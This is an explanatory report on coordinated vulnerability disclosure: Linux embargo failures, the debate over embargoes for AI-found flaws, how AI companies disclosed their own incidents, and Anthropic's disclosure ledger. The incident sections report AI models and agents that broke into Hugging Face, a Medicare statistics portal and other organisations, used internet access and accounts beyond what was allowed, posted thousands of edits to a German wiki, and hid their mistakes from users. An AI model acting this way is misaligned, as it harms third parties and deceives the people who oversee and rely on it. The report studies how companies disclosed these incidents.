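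At the maintainers' request, Kim published a full account and an exploit at 18:59 UTC, four hours after telling the list. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reported that not all the patches were ready, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* described distributions rushing to catch up.

SiCk had not agreed to any embargo, although most reports called this a broken one. SiCk had no contact with anyone on the list, did not know about the 12 May date, and apologised to Kim. The list's rules release its members from secrecy once someone else has published substantially everything, much as a leak ends a permitted delay under European market law. Ending the embargo was therefore correct, even though it came too soon for users. Kim's release of a working exploit the same day was less obviously necessary.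 Distributions needed the explanation, and SiCk had apparently covered only one of the two flaws.

In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026) thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn a fix into an exploit. If that speed is typical, an embargo that begins after the fix is visible may already have failed.

### The argument about AI and embargoes

The day before Copy Fail became public, Stanley asked on the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes on flaws found with AI still had any point. Most published replies went further than the question. Tarreau (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that embargoes now work against security because they leave users exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He thought attackers didn't need the best models, since a determined person could run a small one several times. Allard (2026) replied in the same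 thread that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, added that the company was receiving duplicate reports of this kind during embargoes, but did not say how many.

Stanley also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes:

- Some business contracts promise that an AI service will not learn from what a customer types.
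- New data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than OpenStack's 90-day maximum.
- AI searches are slow and expensive, so the fact that someone could repeat a discovery does not mean that anyone will.

The first two concern secrets leaking through an AI service, and would not stop another group from finding the flaw in the code. The third is relevant to independent discovery but hard to reconcile with Theori's one-hour search. It may still hold for obscure programs that few people would pay to examine. Stanley decided to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, partly because handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental disclosures before distributions had enough warning.

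Tarreau's alternative is to remove unneeded details from the public description of a fix, release the fix quickly, and say little about it. Another participant, Yves-Alexis Perez, objected that this also hides security fixes from the distributions, which cannot examine every change in every project. Copy Fail illustrates this problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would eventually make projects report their security fixes, and that distributions could follow those reports. This would not help anyone before the end of 2027.

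By 20 May, the kernel developers and the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley (Coopersmith, 2026). But Openwall recorded 22 embargoed reports in October, as many as in any month of 2026, with a median embargo of about five days. BIND and Unbound were still giving distributions advance notice, usually of one or two days. So people have kept using short embargoes for the final stage, when a fix exists and distributions need to prepare it.

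### Who was told, and who could end it

There is no public evidence that an insider deliberately leaked the secret in any of these six cases. A second finder ended the Heartbleed embargo, and people reading public changes to Linux ended the embargoes for Spectre, Meltdown and Dirty Frag. Stanley's experience shows that insiders sometimes reveal secrets by accident, so the number of people who know still matters. But adding one more distribution to a private list may be less dangerous than publishing the fix.

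Limiting early disclosure to a small group harms those left out, who are often smaller companies and volunteers. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws, raised the same concern in 2026. According to Tech Brew, about 50 companies and the Pentagon took part under confidentiality agreements that partners had initially requested. Anthropic later changed the terms to let them share findings with outside security teams and the public. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter about the secrecy that no contract should prevent anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

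Ending an embargo is harder when nobody has authority over everyone in it. OpenSSL could end the Heartbleed embargo by releasing its own fix. Vanhoef could set a date for KRACK, but if a vendor would not wait, he could only notify it later about future vulnerabilities. With Copy Fail, the kernel team considered its job finished once the fix was in, the distributions did not know there was a vulnerability to discuss, and Theori chose the disclosure date alone. Participants could avoid some of these problems by naming, before they share any details, one person who may end the embargo early and the events that would require it, such as a second report or public discussion of the fix.

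### Embargoes that ended quietly

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often embargoes fail, because reporters seldom cover the ones that hold. Openwall's log, which partly corrects for this, covers 139 reports made to the distributions list from January to October 2026. Half of them reached the public list within 6.73 days. Most were uneventful, like the six flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, that were due on 29 April and were published that morning.

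Some embargoes in the log ended almost as abruptly as Dirty Frag's. A kernel flaw reported on 14 May was due for publication on 20 May but became public in under three and a half hours. In October, an embargo on a report of compromised certificates from the company eMudhra was meant to last two weeks but ended within a day.

Other embargoes ran late, and hardly anyone noticed. Nine reports took more than 15 days to reach the public list, despite the 14-day limit. Two of them had appeared elsewhere on time. The reporter withdrew a third, and a fourth, for which the reporter had wanted a 90-day embargo, ended up on the public list labelled "AI slop". Of the remaining five, the most delayed was a report of a kernel flaw, which was due on 31 March and appeared on 7 May. The log contains no reason for the delay. Under the list's rules the report was more than a month overdue, but no outsider could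 have known, because nobody had announced that it existed.

The log measures only the time a report spent on this list. It leaves out any weeks or months when a project's own developers knew of the flaw, and it does not record whether attackers used the flaw in the meantime. When a vendor fixes a privately reported flaw and never mentions it, there may be no public record, so nobody can say how often this happens.

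## How AI companies disclosed their own incidents and withheld documents

A company has more reason to stay silent about its own security incident than about a flaw in someone else's software. In three of the seven disclosures below, journalists or outside researchers told the public first.

A company in this position has to tell both the public and the people affected, and a good reason to delay telling the public may not justify a delay in telling the people affected. Publishing details of an unfixed vulnerability may help attackers, but privately warning the system's owner helps only the owner.

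In the table, a dash means there is no confirmed date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff in April 2023 | July 2024 | *The New York Times* |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it that week | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
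| Intrusions into three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | – | – | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | – | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models | From October 2025 | Between May and August 2026 | – | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September 2026 | Australia's prime minister |
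| Intrusions by Google's Gemini models | May 2026 | – | – | September 2026 | A newspaper, then Google |

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. According to the newspaper, executives told staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners, and believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

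Those are reasons to think outsiders didn't need to know. Neither implies that telling them would have done harm, so this was ordinary corporate silence and not a suspension of transparency. OpenAI had made no known promise to publish such incidents, and the SEC's four-day disclosure rule came later and covers only listed companies.

The executives may have been right about the intruder, but they were deciding whether their own company should disclose its breach. One employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to identify the intruder, and OpenAI could have reported the breach to the FBI without making it public.

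### Hugging Face: a quick admission and a slower report

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. It did not yet know whose models were responsible and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected any customer data. The company promised to contact anyone affected and advised users to replace their access tokens, which they could do without knowing who had attacked the company.

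OpenAI published one day after it understood its own part in the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the activity, and on 20 July they connected it with Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) released what it called preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. It withheld most of the technical detail. Its investigation was still open and another software maker had a flaw to fix, so there was still a protective reason to withhold that detail.

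OpenAI's promise to publish the rest became firmer under pressure. On 21 July, OpenAI said it would share more when it had finished investigating, but gave no date. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no timeline. By 29 July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI was promising its account "in the coming weeks". It also announced that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, would publish their own assessment.

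Both reports appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first admission. By any normal reading, OpenAI kept its promise of a report "in the coming weeks", though the phrase is so loose that a report in late September might also have satisfied it. OpenAI had also published updates in the meantime. On 28 July it disclosed that its models had used four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners directly.

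OpenAI's final account included facts that reflected badly on the company and answered two of the questions Arnold and Llerena had raised in July, about how quickly the intrusion was detected and whether there had been earlier warnings. The models had begun their intrusion into Hugging Face eight days before the alert. As early as late May, an internal team had seen agents using internet access they were not supposed to have, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

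That admission makes it harder to say when a company "knows" something. OpenAI told outsiders very quickly after the July alert, but about eight weeks after the first employee saw the warning signs. Counting from the earlier date is somewhat unfair, since no intrusion into Hugging Face had happened by May, but the owners of other websites might have benefited from an earlier warning.

### The Medicare portal: four weeks of silence after discovery

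The review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion uncovered the worst-handled of these cases. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages. On 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent set to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

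- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline that evening.
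- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident.
- **Late September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public.

By Australian dates, the agency therefore heard 83 days after the access, and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted "to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). This explanation deserves some weight, because OpenAI was searching through billions of test and training runs, and a company that sends warnings before checking them will send some false ones.

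It does not justify a four-week delay, though. An open investigation can be a good reason for not publishing, because early accounts are often wrong and may help an attacker, but it was not a good reason to keep the information from Services Australia, which posed no threat to its own portal and was the only party that could take it offline. While OpenAI gathered facts, somebody else might have found the same hole. Kwon didn't defend the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as calling the response "not good enough" and saying that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information".

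The choice of address also caused delay. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that OpenAI's staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. Their email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where outsiders report flaws, so Services Australia handled it much like any other flaw report and at first marked it as low impact. But OpenAI's own model had broken in, which a minister would want to know straight away. OpenAI needed to send the details of the flaw to the security staff and an admission to the people in charge.

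Kwon also had to explain why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, Kwon said that Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had. If so, Altman concealed nothing, but the security team's record had gone weeks without reaching him. If a disclosure deadline ran from when the chief executive learned of a breach, it would not have started by the time of that meeting.

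OpenAI deserves credit for reviewing its old test runs. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. A company that never did such a review would have had nothing to disclose late. Penalties for late disclosure have to allow for this, or the safest course for a company will be to skip the review.

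The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay in informing the public. On 18 September, a ministerial staffer who had read about OpenAI's new disclosure deadlines asked whether OpenAI might publish the incident under them. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless the company and the agency both agreed.

The government had a protective reason to stay silent until the portal went offline on the evening of 15 September. After that, the agency was still searching its logs for other activity, which was a weaker but real reason. The documents also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, but delaying disclosure for that reason would not have protected anyone's data. Still, the government published roughly two weeks after the email arrived, about half the time OpenAI had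 taken to send it.

OpenAI has since disclosed an incident faster at least once. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI staff had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours because of new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not.

### Incidents that OpenAI treated as research

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier. Nolan's main complaint in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used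 a German wiki website* (2026) was that OpenAI had stayed silent during those weeks.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation. The company said it had long regarded *misalignment*, in which a model does things its developers did not intend, as mostly a research question, and had reported it in research publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face intrusion had damaged the security of OpenAI and others, so the company followed its security incident procedure and published within a day. OpenAI added that it had already reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

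This is a plausible account of how an incident can end up not clearly covered by either procedure. But it includes no claim that publishing would have hurt anyone, so it gives no protective reason for the delay. The research route is also poorly suited to this kind of event. OpenAI normally publishes a system card when it launches a model, so a finding about a model it never launches might not appear in one. The wiki's owner would have learned very little from a general remark about unintended internet use.

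OpenAI denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and the claim remains unproved, but the company has confirmed that it kept silent about the incident. It also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings before publication. Gizmodo noted that two unnamed people had told Reuters that OpenAI already knew of the incident, in which case it did not need the findings to know what had happened.

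On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission. Such searches can find only activity that left traces on public pages, so they would not have uncovered something like the Medicare access.

### OpenAI's new deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and published rules for disclosing future ones. It had promised the rules on 5 September for "the coming weeks". The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026).

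The six cases included models that hid their mistakes from users and models that uploaded files to public websites without asking. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several of them. Based on those dates, OpenAI published one case 38 days after discovering it, another after 69 days, and at least two after 114 days. It had originally planned to release several cases together, which saves effort but delays the first case in a batch until the last is ready.

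Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the new process. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, with no stated number of days |

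OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. It may delay details for security or legal reasons, or because of its coordinated disclosure obligations. If colleagues decide against disclosing a case, an employee can take it to senior leaders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the process is meant to inform the public even before OpenAI has investigated a case or corrected the behaviour.

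These rules clearly improve on what OpenAI had in writing before. The incident section of OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to analysing whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". It sets no deadline of OpenAI's own for telling the people affected or the public, so nobody could have shown that the silence over Medicare in August broke it.

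The new rules might not have changed that. If OpenAI had placed the Medicare case on the 12-day track on 12 August, publication would have been due on 28 August, almost two weeks before it wrote to the agency. But because the case involved a third party, it would probably have gone on the track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI has thus set firm dates for cases that mostly concern its own models and left the date open for cases where its models have affected third parties. It has a reason to do so, since publishing before a victim has fixed the vulnerability could make things worse. The remedy would be a separate deadline for telling the victim privately. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately, which is the right rule, though a statement at a hearing is easier to forget than a written policy.

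OpenAI also decides which cases count. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no framework with explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI hoped to help shape one. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, the analyst Lian Jye Su calls the process a step in the right direction but points out that it is internal and voluntary. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but the public knows the names of only a few of those organisations and so can do little to check the company's choices.

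### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, in incidents dating back to April. The disclosure came more than three months after the first incident. The Indian Express lists Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI among the companies that reported such events months afterwards.

That measure may be unfair to Anthropic, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't found. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts since the Hugging Face intrusion. If Anthropic found the three cases during that review, it published them within about two weeks of finding them. The long delay would then have been in detection, and the fair criticism would be that Anthropic had not looked sooner. Without knowing when Anthropic told the three organisations,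 nobody can judge whether it treated them better than OpenAI treated Services Australia.

According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic also paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities for several weeks, then required outside testers to use a more secure environment with no internet access by default. *Policy Pulse* objects that this narrowed independent scrutiny just as the models became more dangerous. The pause at least had a protective purpose, since more tests in the same environments might have led to more break-ins.

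Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had been involved in intrusions in May, but only after a newspaper had reported them. The gap of about four months is roughly as long as Anthropic's, but a company gets less credit for confirming a press report than for volunteering the news. The delay was much worse if Google found the intrusions in May and kept quiet than if it had only recently discovered them. A company can show which happened by publishing the date of discovery alongside the date of the incident, as OpenAI did for its six cases.

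### What Australia has decided since October

Kwon and Anthropic's policy head for Australia both told the inquiry that they would welcome a law on reporting such incidents, and acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their discretion. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard, and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. He was right that a rule was missing, and the inquiry drew the same lesson, although blaming the lack of a rule is convenient for a company after a failure.

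The committee sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee proposed placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. A disclosure deadline alone cannot help if no one outside a company knows that an incident has occurred, and the proposal addresses this weakness.

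On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own departments and agencies. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government also announced standards that would require the most advanced AI companies to report incidents promptly to a new regulator, but it still has to legislate.

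The government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings. It may have had good reason to withhold details of its own defences, but that would hardly justify withholding an account of who told whom and when. Much of that account became public on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released the emails and text messages at a senator's request.

The committee's final report contains 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), they include clear deadlines for incident reports and limits on how regulators may use them. A regulator could not penalise a company based on information the company was legally required to hand over, but it could investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what it found. This would partly address the problem of companies preferring not to look for incidents. However,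 a regulator that learned of an incident only from the company's report would have to find other evidence before it could impose a penalty.

### GPT-2: a model released in stages

AI companies also withhold models and documents, and the best-known case ended with the model's full release. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a small version and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

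| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

OpenAI did several things right. It announced on the first day what it was withholding and why, so outsiders could argue with the decision, and many did. It set a date for reviewing the decision and published the review six days after that date. In May, it began giving selected researchers the larger versions so they could study the risks. It released the full model less than nine months after announcing it.

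Whether the delay prevented any harm is unclear. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start, as critics who accused the company of seeking publicity had argued. Secrecy was already losing its value by August, when two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

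OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. It had continued with its stages anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. This was a different reason from preventing abuse, but OpenAI was open about the change, and the new reason applied for only a couple of months.

OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 model, but it never released the collection of web pages it used to train the model, which it had also withheld in February. Few people complained, perhaps because the model had attracted nearly all the attention.

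### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

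Google told the news site TechCrunch that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available, which happened in June. By that standard the card was two months early, though critics considered it three weeks late. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, told TechCrunch that the card was also sparse. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

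Neither promise set a deadline, so Google did not miss one. But the critics' reading is better, because the White House promise covered public releases, and anyone who could use the model in March was exposed to whatever risks it posed, whether or not Google called it experimental. Google did not claim that publishing the card earlier would have helped anyone misuse the model, so there was no safety reason for the delay to weigh against the promise.

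The same dispute could arise under OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI promises details of safety assessments "when a model launches", but a company may not regard a limited trial as a launch. California's law avoids most of this problem by tying the report to deployment.

### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

When Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, partners had to keep what they found with the Mythos model inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part.

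Both fears concern real harm, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. A partner worried about becoming a target can keep its name out of an announcement and still warn another company about a flaw. A flaw with no fix may justify secrecy towards the public, but not towards another company whose product contains the same code. The original terms imposed more secrecy than either fear justified, and they had no end date.

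In May, under pressure from members of Congress and others, Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms for Project Glasswing partners. Partners may now disclose that they take part and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners must still follow the usual limits, which include allowing reasonable time for a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker. Anthropic presented the change as an adjustment to a maturing programme. That may be true, but the original terms had no end date, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have changed without the pressure.

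The new terms allow partners to share findings but do not require it. A partner that finds a flaw in widely used software can still say nothing, perhaps because it has fixed its own copy and sees no benefit in the extra work. Critics quoted by The Next Web also object that the 40 to 50 organisations in the programme still see the findings first, and that everyone else now depends on what those organisations choose to pass on. Anthropic has answered that defenders need a head start before attackers obtain similar models. That is a fair reason to limit access to the model, but not to withhold warnings from other defenders.

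## Checking a disclosure promise against the public record: Anthropic's ledger

Since 22 May 2026, Anthropic has kept a public record of the flaws its models find in other people's software. Outsiders can use it to check Anthropic's disclosure promise, a 90-day target in its old policy, which still governs reports made before January 2027. The record consists of a dashboard of totals and a *disclosure ledger* with one line per finding. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has checked both since they appeared. In November, Anthropic conceded that some serious flaws had passed the deadline and were still secret.

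### How a finding moves through the ledger

Each line of the ledger begins with a hash commitment, the fingerprint of a text that Anthropic is still withholding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how more detail appears as its case advances.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a "date committed" |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
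| When the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a fuller account |

In the second stage, the ledger gives a flaw's status as "disclosed". The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means Anthropic has told the maintainer, but the public still doesn't know which project has the flaw. Coopersmith also noticed that the project and flaw type stayed hidden until the project had fixed the bug. Anthropic promises more than that in its description, because a disclosure window can close without a fix.

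### A hash worked by hand

A hash function turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Anthropic uses one called SHA-3-512, which is impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy hash function shows the idea. It numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and starts with a total of zero. For each letter, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 997. For the word DOOR, the running totals are 4, 139, 336 and 464, so the hash is 464.

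Suppose a researcher publishes the number 464 in March and the word DOOR in June. Anyone can repeat the sum and confirm that it matches. If she had changed the word to MOOR, the sum would be 390 and readers would know she had altered it.

The toy version is too weak for real use because it has only 997 possible results. The researcher could easily find another word that also gives 464, and a reader could try every word in a dictionary to guess the secret. The number of possible SHA-3-512 results has 155 digits, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same result. Guessing the text is also impractical if it is long and specific enough.

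Each text Anthropic hashes contains the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings at the time, and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the attack. Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and removes the spaces between them, since one stray space would change the hash. After publication, a reader can download the text, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If the outside firm that reviewed the flaw has since changed its severity rating, the public account shows both the old and the new rating.

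### What the hash leaves open

A match proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove the "date committed". Anthropic (2026) warns on the dashboard that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. The safest date to use is therefore that of the earliest copy of the ledger that lists the hash and was kept by someone outside the company.

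The hashes can't show that the list is complete, because a finding with no hash leaves no trace in it. In June, Garrity noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw found by Mythos that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing. The dashboard listed it by November, so the omission was probably an oversight, but an outsider could catch it only because the flaw was already well known.

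Other omissions may be deliberate. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but the dashboard's comparison of severity ratings, which covers the firm-reviewed findings in the ledger, includes only 1,868. Some of the rest will be duplicates or bugs that others had already reported. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed, so the 90 days have not begun for those.

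A hash also doesn't oblige anyone to publish the text behind it. Anthropic never deletes a hash, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn or as a duplicate of another. If it does so before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash and the commitment date, and can't check whether a supposed duplicate covers the same bug as the other entry. Anthropic can therefore remove an entry from the publication queue without outside verification, though there is no sign that it has used these labels to hide anything.

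In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this objection, since Anthropic can no longer invent a finding later or quietly rewrite an existing one. Readers still have to trust Anthropic about what it left out and when it will publish.

### The counts on 2 November

On 2 November 2026, the dashboard showed 37,966 *candidates*, which are all the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had suggested, counted before anyone checked them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. The table compares these counts with earlier ones. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

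| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | – | 2 | 1,654 |

The candidates are a poor measure of what Anthropic owes the public, because many will turn out to be harmless or wrong. Not all of the 5,087 reports are subject to a deadline, either. Outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of them, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers with a warning that they might include false alarms.

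According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), unreviewed findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner carry no mandatory 90-day deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding. It is less clear whether the same rule covers the 1,129 unreviewed reports that Anthropic had already sent by May, months before the scanner opened. The November announcement did not settle this, because it excluded unreviewed findings from the new deadlines without giving the deadline they do follow (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

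### VulnCheck's three checks

Garrity made the first check on 9 June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten findings were still hidden after more than 90 days, and another 168 would reach 90 days within a month. Garrity called the ledger a meaningful first step and treated the next 30 days as the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy.

Garrity's count of ten is probably approximate. The 90 days start when the finding is reported to the maintainer, and according to Anthropic's description, the ledger doesn't give that date for hidden findings. Garrity didn't say which date he used instead. If he counted from the commitment date, some of the ten may have had a few days or weeks left.

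In August, Open Source Security (2026) asked in a podcast with Garrity where all the Glasswing flaws were, since they should have been going public by then. In his second check, on 8 September, Garrity reported that the ledger had not been updated from 22 May until the previous week. Anthropic's own notes mention an update dated 26 August. On either date, the ledger had gone about three months without an update, and the deadlines for all 168 findings had passed during that time.

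The updates also arrive in large batches. As a result, Garrity found, the ledger's "public reveal" dates don't match the days the findings appeared. Using those dates to measure lateness would make some publications look more punctual than they were.

Garrity's third check, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is the harshest. He counted 217 findings marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. He called the results a staggering failure. He also questioned how the share of reviewed findings that proved real could have risen to 94.2% while withdrawals and duplicates accumulated.

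KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of Garrity's figures, points out that his post ends with an advertisement for the products of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. KIberblick's publisher has an interest too, since it runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws. *Glasswing* found that Garrity had copied the numbers correctly but read too much into some of them. For instance, the 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic also openly counts real bugs that somebody else had already reported, so a rise in duplicates doesn't contradict that figure.

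Garrity also described the ledger's 7,349 entries as "made public". Most show neither the project nor the type of flaw, so the public knows only that they exist.

### Why 217 and 629 differ

The dashboard counts 629 findings for which a maintainer has released a patch since receiving the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger has 217 entries with the status "fixed". KIberblick treats the 217 as part of the 629, which leaves 412 patched findings to account for.

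They are probably among the entries marked "disclosed". According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the ledger had 4,866 of those. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported. So there seems to be no separate group of patched findings, only entries whose status has not been updated.

The dashboard's patch count weakens Garrity's claim that repairs have stalled. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between his last two checks, but the dashboard gained 208 patches, so maintainers were patching considerably faster than the ledger's status column indicates.

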